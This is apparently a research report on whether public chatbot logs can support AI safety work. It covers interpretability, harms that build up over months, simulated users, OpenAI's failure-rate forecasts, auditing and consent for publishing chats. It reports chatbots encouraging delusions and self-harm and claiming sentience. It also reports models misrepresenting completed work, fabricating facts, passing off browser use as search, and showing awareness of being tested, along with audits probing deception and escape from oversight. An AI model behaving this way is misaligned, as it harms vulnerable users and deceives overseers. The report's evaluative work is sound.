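Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and they use chat collections mainly as a supply of ordinary text. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. To train one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activity. *Breaking the Block* (2025) used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for this, combined with other public sets of instructions and answers.

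In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study why models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 35% of the text for the autoencoders they trained. The harmful requests came from other sources, mainly a benchmark of 7,745 questions that they translated from English into seven other languages. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a related tool, the crosscoder, to compare a raw model with its chat version. They trained it on a mixture of web and chat text and found features for false information and for several kinds of refusal.

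Synthetic dialogues would probably work nearly as well for this research. Training the same autoencoder with and without the real chats would test this directly, by showing whether features for, say, typing mistakes or jailbreaks disappear when the chats are left out.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) relied even less on the public logs in *The Assistant Axis*. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how far it has drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. To find it, they had three open models answer 240 questions while playing up to 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M only to measure how much of a model's normal activity the roles account for, with a sample of 18,777 replies, and to get a typical scale for their adjustments. By stopping the models from drifting too far, they cut harmful replies to one set of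 jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on other tests.

| Project | Real conversations used | Could synthetic text have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|
| *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* | 14,727 prompts from WildChat | No |
| Classifier by Zheng and colleagues | About 6,000 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for training, 110 messages for testing | Mostly for training, poorly for testing |
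| Jailbreak benchmark by the same team | 50 conversations | In part |
| WildGuard, by Rao and colleagues | 1,888 prompts, plus jailbreak tactics found in the logs | For direct requests, but less well for jailbreaks |
| Detectors by Akpinar and colleagues | None for training, 10,066 WildChat replies and other real logs for checking | It did for training, but not for checking |
| Realism tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues | 20 WildChat conversations and 20 donated coding sessions | No, though more donated transcripts could |
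| Autoencoders by Upadhyaya and Sikdar | 35% of the training text | Probably |
| Role experiments by Lu and colleagues | 18,777 replies, for measurement | Probably |

### Harm that develops over months

Some harms develop too slowly to show up in the public collections. In a 2026 essay on the shortage of research data, the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, discusses Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen in April 2025. According to court filings described in the essay, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. Over the following months it became his confidant and mentioned suicide six times more often than he did. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the center advised the family's lawyers. But the public knows how the relationship changed only because his family looked for the conversations and went to court.

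The center wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across many sessions, know which features, such as memory, were switched on, and link the transcripts to measures such as loneliness. It criticises WildChat for its uncertain origins, old models and unrepresentative users. The last two criticisms are fair, but the first is overstated, since Ai2 ran the chatbot and recorded the conversations itself.

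WildChat contains short histories for a few people. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sampled 100 users with at least ten conversations each. It used the earlier conversations to infer each person's preferences and the last five to test whether a model could adapt to them. Ten conversations may be enough to learn that someone prefers short answers, but they are unlikely to show a person losing touch with reality over six months.

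The most detailed evidence on that comes from logs that users donated. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. Some volunteered through a survey and others through a support group, the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. The researchers read samples, listed 28 behaviours to look for, and used a Gemini model to check each message for them.

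The chatbots often encouraged the users' beliefs. They claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 17%.

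Everyone in the study had been harmed, so it cannot show how common such harm is. It also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well, so the chatbots' flattery and declarations of love may be just as frequent in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative and ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

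The study also shows why researchers want the text itself. Two researchers on the study read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. A researcher with only Gemini's counts would have overstated the number of violent messages by 62%.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, uses logs from 18 of these people to test newer models. It splits the logs into 589 excerpts of about 19 messages each. A model is given the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which an LLM judge scores for 16 behaviours. The model then gets the original conversation up to the user's next message, without its own earlier reply.

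Replies in the original excerpts showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for replies from GPT-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the team deliberately picked harmful excerpts. When the team reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, it showed delusional behaviour only 50.3% of the time.

More important for this question, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when Moore and colleagues added another 350 earlier messages before the excerpts. WildChat has few conversations long enough to show this effect, and the team did not release the longer versions because they could not reliably de-identify so much text.

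*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more people in less detail. It draws on 185 first- and second-hand reports, 102 of which showed signs of delusions. The researchers keep the written accounts private and consider requests for the coded data. Reports like these can show patterns in who is harmed and when the harm began, but readers must rely on people's memories of what the chatbot wrote.

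All three projects could continue without the public collections. Research on long-term harm depends heavily on real conversations but very little on their open release. Another collection like WildChat would not help it much because it needs people's complete histories, which are also the hardest logs to publish safely.

### Rare harms, new models and agents

Public collections are also too small for studying the rarest harms. If a model gave someone real help with a serious attack in 1 conversation in 100,000, the 244,484 conversations in *sharetrawl* would include two or three cases. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would add about 244 false alarms. The collection might well contain no real cases, since few people planning an attack would publish a link to the conversation. More common harms are easier to study, and 783 conversations in the collection carry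 a self-harm label.

For the most serious misuse, researchers usually write the dangerous requests themselves. These tests can show whether a model will help, but learning how often people make such requests, or whether they phrase them in ways the testers never considered, would take a company's production data.

Almost all public agent logs are about programming, so losing them would make little difference to research on other kinds of agents. *sharetrawl* includes 2,126 conversations with Manus, an agent that carries out tasks for its users, but these are less than 1% of the collection.

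### The case for constructed tests and simulated users

Much alignment research doesn't need logs of real conversations. Interpretability researchers need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and almost any text to run through it. Researchers who worry that a model might sabotage its developers can't wait for this to happen in ordinary use, so they construct a situation in which it could. They can then change one detail, such as whether a human is available to ask, and see whether the model behaves differently. Invented conversations also don't put anyone's privacy at risk.

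Unlike recorded users, simulated users played by a language model can also react to what the new model writes. Lu and colleagues used simulated users to show that models tend to drift out of character in therapy-like conversations and discussions about their own nature, but mostly stay in character during coding and writing.

The Center for Humane Technology replies that nobody knows whether simulated users behave like people, and that finding out would take a huge set of real conversations. It adds that logs of real use contain no test for a model to detect. But that advantage shrinks once researchers turn the logs into a test. In *DelusionEval*, the software that replaced people's names sometimes used full names with professional titles, which may have been odd enough for a model to identify the conversation as a possible test.

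There is good evidence that simulated users differ from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator pursued real users' goals in new conversations. A language model then described how each user behaved. The team grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of users behave identically.

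For coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, and the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. The simulators were fairly good at imitating what people request and the background they give, but worse at imitating their style. Some of the gap may be due to the models used in the conversations. The WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the simulated users to a newer Qwen model, and real people might also behave differently with a newer model.

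Researchers can check simulators without public logs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent that served the simulated customers. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and changed course instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

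So the center is right that simulated users need checking against real people, but wrong that this always takes a giant set of logs. One successful check is not enough, however, because a simulator needs testing on the kind of conversation researchers want to use it for. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was nearly as close to real users as the best simulator in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, but it scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks.

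For many kinds of conversation, such as refund requests, researchers can check simulated users against conversations with recruited volunteers. Other conversations involve experiences, such as delusions, that volunteers can't develop on request and that no ethics board would let researchers try to cause. For these, researchers can check simulated users only against logs, public or private, from people who had the experience.

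## Whether old public logs predict how current models behave

The replies in public collections mostly come from outdated models, and newer models make far fewer mistakes. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* took 2,000 one-message exchanges from WildChat and had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same messages. An LLM judge found a failure in 41.7% of the original exchanges and in under 10% of the new ones. But the share of replies that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

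The old replies are therefore a poor guide to current models. The users' messages may still be more useful, because researchers can give them to any new model. But that study had no way to check whether its new failure rates match those in real use. OpenAI has the logs needed for such a check, and published the results of one in June 2026.

### How Deployment Simulation works

The check uses Deployment Simulation, the method that OpenAI developed to estimate a model's failure rates before release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

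1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the current model. Keep that message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have an LLM judge label each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
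5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

In the case of the woman with the damp flat, the software would keep her pasted letter, the first draft and her request to mention her son's asthma. It would delete the second draft and have the new model write its own. The judge might then check whether the new model falsely claims to have looked up a repair rule.

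The method tests one reply at a time, so it can't show how the woman would have responded to the new draft or how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

The GPT-5.4 analysis covered 20 categories. Some are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Others are forms of misalignment, such as telling users that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. One form of misalignment, "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

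### Results on OpenAI's own traffic

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The typical forecast was close to the real rate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. But some forecasts were far off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

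In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation predicted whether the rate of a disallowed-content category would rise or fall from one model to the next. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from hard prompts, which OpenAI had picked because they made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any of the hard prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation still leads by 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10, but that is a small difference on very few cases.

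A simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would fail as often as the previous one, did about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among categories where rates had changed a lot, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11. Outsiders don't have the previous model's rates either. If a company published them for every model, outsiders would have a forecast roughly as good as the private simulation, without anyone releasing a conversation.

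Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from using slightly old conversations. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Conversations a few months old therefore do little harm, but WildChat is much older and comes from a different product.

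### The same test with WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise using WildChat instead of OpenAI's recent logs. They took about 100,000 random conversations from the first WildChat release and had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories. For each model, Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates from roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations.

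There was little reason to expect old public logs to predict how current models behave. WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their chats, and they were talking to models much weaker than today's through a basic chat window.

Even so, WildChat gave a fair idea of which failures are common and which are rare. The rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the prediction is 10 failures in 100,000, the real number is very likely between about 1 and 110. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect.

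Williams and colleagues report a similar test on only three of the five models. The two sets of figures are easy to mix up:

| Measure | Three models (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), from Williams and colleagues | Five models (the same three plus o3 and GPT-5), from Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all categories | 2.44-fold with WildChat, 1.75-fold with recent private data | – |
| Average error, misalignment only | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
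| The same, when the judge can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Range that holds 95% of predictions | – | About elevenfold either way |
| Comparing models with one another | Picks the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

OpenAI sums up WildChat's accuracy as "roughly threefold", a figure that describes the three newer models. Adding o3 and GPT-5 raised the average misalignment error from 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold. If every model counts equally and nothing else differed between the analyses, the errors for those two must have averaged about 5.3-fold. Both are closer in age to WildChat than the other three models are, so the age of the conversations probably doesn't explain why they were harder to predict.

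Old messages can also bring out new kinds of misbehaviour, at least when the new model has its usual tools. GPT-5.1 did its calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although WildChat's original chatbots had no browser and so could not have misbehaved this way.

The bottom row of the table is less encouraging. Predictions based on WildChat pick the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

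The gap between 2.44-fold and 1.75-fold shows how much accuracy an auditor loses by using WildChat, but not how much of the loss comes from its age. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It compares samples of 1,000 English messages from WildChat using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, with lower scores for bigger differences. Messages from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and messages from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. Within WildChat's first year or so, messages therefore differed far more by place than by period.

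Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned small models on some of the conversations and tested them on others. They split WildChat into twelve periods. When tested on the eighth period, a model trained on the first four lost 53% of its comparisons with a model trained on everything up to then, and tied 15%. When the training and test conversations came from different groups of users, the loss rate averaged 88%. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, because these small models were trained on the old logs, while OpenAI's models only responded to them. It suggests that new logs from the same sort of users would add less than logs from people WildChat never reached.

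### Auditing without the model's reasoning

Outside auditors work with old data, and companies usually don't show them the raw reasoning that current models produce at length before answering. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on that reasoning. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

Sheahan and Carroll therefore ran the grading again, showing the judge only the tool calls and final replies. The average misalignment error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. With three models, it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, which could be chance. The error grew much more than average in some categories. It roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as settled. Auditors who can't see the reasoning can still count hateful replies, but they shouldn't put much trust in their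 counts of lies.

This run used OpenAI's full set of live safeguards so that the results would reflect the product as people use it, which means it did not completely reproduce an outsider's position. An outsider who tests the same model through its API, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* did, will not get exactly what ChatGPT's users get. That may add more error, and nobody has measured how much.

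### What a threefold error means for a decision

Suppose an outside group runs a new model on 100,000 WildChat conversations and finds 10 replies that encourage self-harm. With a threefold error, the real rate could be from about 3 to 30 in 100,000. If the group had planned to issue a public warning at 100 in 100,000, it can decide against one with some confidence. If its limit was 20, it still doesn't know whether the real rate is above the limit. Threefold is only the average error, and an elevenfold error would put the real rate at 110, above either limit.

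Comparisons between models need more care. If two models have estimated failure rates of 10 and 20 in 100,000, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the real rates might be 30 and about 7, which reverses the order. The order is certain only if the estimates differ by more than a factor of nine. In practice a reversal is less likely, because some errors affect both models equally. If WildChat has too few conversations about self-harm, estimates of that failure will be too low for every model, but the order may still be right.

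Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in how often GPT-5 models produced disallowed content from one model to the next, across nine categories. The median change was about 1.5-fold, and only four reached threefold. Two of those four were in extremism, where the rates never rose above 5 in 100,000. So WildChat's usual error is larger than most of the changes a developer or regulator would want to detect before a release.

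WildChat is more useful for deciding what to study first. An outside group with time for only a few careful studies could use it to learn that a model reports unfinished work as complete far more often than it produces extremist propaganda. If one failure is a hundred times as common as the other, a threefold error in the estimated rates would rarely change which one to study first.

### Failures too rare to find

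A sample of 100,000 conversations can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing at least one case in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations (p = 0.00003) should appear three times on average in 100,000 conversations, but the chance of finding no cases is still (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| True rate | Average number of cases in 100,000 | Chance of seeing at least one |
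|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Finding no failures therefore means only that the failure rate is probably below 0.003%. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. At that volume, failures in 0.003% of replies would still mean about 75,000 failures a day.

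A single observed failure is also weak evidence of how common that failure is. One case in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

Detecting unknown failures requires even larger samples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could expect to catch any kind that appeared in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The same reasoning applied to 100,000 WildChat conversations gives a limit of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

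If outsiders used all 3.2 million public WildChat conversations, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in a million conversations, though the many near-copies would reduce that chance. Rare failures are hard to measure even with larger private datasets. OpenAI does not expect its own experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate to account for this. This would help with known dangers, but not with new ones that old conversations don't trigger.

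### Predictions for agentic use

WildChat's predictions were worst for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their eight misalignment categories as most relevant to agentic use:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising background work
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that the "raw" errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

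The figure of 37 can't be on the same scale as Sheahan and Carroll's other figures. The smallest possible error is onefold, a perfect prediction, so if six of the eight misalignment categories had errors at least 37 times that, the average over all eight would be at least 28-fold. They report 3.6-fold. They don't define the raw measure behind the 37, which may leave out the small correction that Williams and colleagues add to every count. Without that correction, a category with almost no cases can produce a very large ratio. Predictions for the six categories were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the weakness is real, but 37 shouldn't be used as a multiplier for forecasts.

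These six categories come from ChatGPT conversations, most of which involve far less tool use than a coding agent's work, so the test provides very little evidence about agents that edit files or run commands for an hour.

Simulating such agents is hard even for the company that built them. A new model may open a file that the old one never touched, and whose contents aren't in the log. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. With only basic information, the simulated sessions fooled a judge 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost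 what it would be if the judge were guessing.

Outsiders rarely have all of that. Code from public repositories can replace some of it, but few sessions end up usable. The SWE-chat study was left with 206 out of 8,866.

Better simulation doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it thought it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so test awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its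 internal use of the model, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

Ordinary chat is much easier to imitate. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each set of conventional tests.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They set no fixed categories because companies differ on what they allow. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic developed that tests models in invented scenarios.

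Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the order was nearly the same. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models came out in the same order. (Some of the Petri scores had no names attached, so Sheahan and Carroll worked out which model was which from the release dates.)

This is surprising, because the two tests have little in common. Petri is designed to provoke deception, self-preservation and attempts to escape oversight over many turns. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

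Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. In that case, an inexpensive test on ordinary chats would give some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failings, such as making things up or going along with requests too readily. Then the agreement would show only that both tests measure general quality, and a model could do well on both while still being willing to deceive its developers.

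The second explanation seems more likely, partly because much of the agreement could come from models improving over time. Scores on both tests improved in newer models, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in much the same order. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a better test, as would comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's scores for deception alone. Until someone makes these comparisons, the 0.973 is no reason to replace audits for dangerous behaviour with public chat logs.

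The ranking also relied on an OpenAI model to judge competitors' models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that this judge may favour replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Using o3 as the judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two could easily share a bias. A judge from another company would be a more informative check for that bias.

### Who can check the predictions

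The judge's errors matter less in the main WildChat test, because it graded both the predicted and the real conversations. If it flags too many harmless replies, it should do so in both sets, and the predicted rate may still be close to the real one. So the test shows that WildChat predicts how often OpenAI's judge will flag a reply. How reliably those flags indicate real harm depends on how well OpenAI checked its judge and chose its categories.

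All the real rates came from ChatGPT, and only from the part of its traffic that OpenAI included. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI models, so it may suit those models better than others. Williams and colleagues say they don't know whether it works as well for other companies' models, and in Anthropic's 2026 pilot WildChat was a poor match for Claude traffic. Auditors therefore don't know whether the threefold figure applies to Claude or Gemini.

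Outsiders can download WildChat, generate new replies and grade them, but they can't check how accurate the resulting rates are because only OpenAI has the real ones. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its own method looks better if it also works on public data. Still, it published unflattering figures, including the 21-fold miss and the lack of any overall gain over the previous model's rates. It also registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance, and revised them after the model's release but before anyone had looked at the real rates.

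The check will also need repeating as models change. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the WildChat test, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its own forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The newer simulation appears more accurate, with a median error of 1.2-fold when simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic. But that figure reflects only how realistic the setup is, and excludes any error from using conversations with an older model.

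The WildChat test used conversations up to May 2024, but the second release runs to July 2025. OpenAI could run the same models on the later conversations and see whether the error falls from 2.44-fold toward the 1.75-fold error on its private data. If it does, fresh logs from volunteers are worth collecting even when the volunteers are unusual. Otherwise, a new collection would need different users or a product closer to the one people use.

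## Consent and legal grounds for publication

Before collecting new conversations or releasing stored ones, a publisher needs to know whether the participants agreed to let strangers read them. Agreeing to let a company store a chat, or even train a model on it, is not enough, because publication, unlike storage, cannot be undone by deleting the log.

### What valid consent requires

People who consent should know that the text will become public, not only that researchers may study it. They should also have some idea of what it could reveal, which is the hardest condition to meet. The tenant with the damp flat could spot her own name in a log, but she probably wouldn't realise that a job application and a question about buses could identify her without it. People should be able to refuse without losing anything they depend on, and to change their minds afterwards.

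The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has similar conditions. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Specific consent is hard to get for a public dataset, because nobody knows in advance what people will do with it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which are still a draft, offer two options. Researchers can ask for broad consent to an area of research if they follow ethical standards and add safeguards to compensate for the consent being less specific, or they can use dynamic consent, which means asking again as each new project takes shape.

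Consent to an area of research would cover too little for an open release such as WildChat, whose licence allows any use, including advertising. A publisher who keeps no contact details also can't go back and ask users for further consent.

### How the existing methods compare

WildChat comes closest to meeting the conditions, since its users agreed twice to publication before they could chat. Those who refused could still use GPT-3.5 for free on OpenAI's own site, though GPT-4 cost $20 a month there. But when users agreed, they couldn't yet judge what their conversations would reveal. And because Ai2 required no account, a user who wants a conversation deleted has no good way to prove they wrote it.

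LMSYS-Chat-1M relies on visitors having accepted the site's terms of use. That is weak evidence that they knew about publication, because few people read terms, even plainly written ones.

A company's general privacy policy is an even weaker basis for publication. People who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models agreed to internal use, not to a release that their colleagues could download. A company that wants to publish production data should ask users separately for permission, much as Anthropic told the participants in an interview study that it would publish what they said. The best time to ask is after a conversation, when the user can reread it and decide whether to release that particular one. Probably few people would agree, and those who did would be unusual. WildChat's users were also unusual, but their conversations still gave rough forecasts for ChatGPT.

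| Method | Knew the text would become public | Could judge what it reveals | Free to refuse | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat's opt-in | Yes | Only in part, having agreed before chatting | Mostly | Hard without an account |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M's terms of use | Only if they read the terms | Only in part, for the same reason | Yes, other chatbots were free | Hard without an account |
| Harvested share links | Knew others could open the link, not that anyone would collect it | Better, since the conversation already existed | Nobody asked them | On request, in *sharetrawl* |
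| General privacy policy | No | No | Less so for people who depend on the product | Only from the company's own copy |

### The argument over share links

*sharetrawl* describes its conversations as containing personal information that "people chose to share". That choice is the main argument for harvesting share links. A link exists only if someone creates it, and many people then post it on a forum to get attention. Researchers study public posts all the time. Data brokers can collect the same pages, so barring researchers would protect nobody. Harvesting also supplies conversations with Claude, Gemini and Grok, which WildChat lacks.

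The main argument against publishing conversations harvested from shared links is that many people create a link to show a conversation to one person. Such a link is public only in the sense that anyone who has the address can open it. Once someone harvests the conversation into a dataset, strangers can search it for names, illnesses or employers, and deleting the link no longer removes the text.

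Users who share a conversation may not understand who can find it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in August 2025 Google was found to be indexing ChatGPT conversations, which exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. The paper describes these conversations as inadvertently shared. OpenAI said that users had to create a link and then tick a box to let search engines find it, and it removed the option. These accounts can both be true, in which case even two deliberate steps did not make users understand that strangers would find their medical records. Creating a share link is only the first of those steps, so anyone collecting shared conversations shouldn't treat it as consent to publication in a dataset.

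Where a harvester found a link is also evidence of whether the user meant the conversation to be public. Someone who posts their own conversation on Reddit has chosen to show it to strangers. A link in a database of scanned websites may be there because the recipient, or a security program, submitted it. *sharetrawl* records the origin of many of its links, so its maintainers could keep those from public posts and drop those from scans and archives. They would lose some conversations, but they could argue much more strongly that the remaining users meant theirs to be read. They would still need to check that the person who posted a link was the one who had the conversation.

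### What users expect

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances.

Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The recipient, purpose and safeguards varied at random, and only the safeguards made a detectable difference. Collecting data without telling users lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Ratings were not detectably higher for a public AI research dataset than for personalised advertising,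 or for a university than for an insurance company. Publishers therefore can't assume that people will accept a release because it serves research.

Participants objected to secrecy, but the survey doesn't clearly show that they preferred being asked for consent to being told about the collection. Telling people scored only 0.4 points below asking them, a difference that could easily be chance. The safeguards also had small effects. The estimates for a university computer scientist who creates a public dataset with all the safeguards add up to a rating of about 43, still below the neutral point of 50. One reason may be that the scenarios mentioned only that someone had asked for consent, not that the participant had agreed.

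There is some evidence that people would accept a trade like WildChat's. When participants were asked whether they would give a chatbot access to their chatbot history in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month, their answers averaged 61 out of 100, compared with 25 for their email. But they were not asked about making the history public.

Many users may also not know who reads their chats now. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably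 don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

That is one worker's guess about what users think. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues did not believe their chats were safe, and on average they rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 out of 100. But vaguely suspecting that chats may leak is different from agreeing to publish them. The report is also a warning for publishers, because a detail that OpenAI's filter misses reaches a limited number of contractors, while anyone could read a detail missed in an open release.

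### People who agreed to nothing

Even a user's full consent doesn't cover the other people in a log. A parent may be able to consent for a young son with asthma, but a user can't consent for her landlord or for a sister whose depression she describes.

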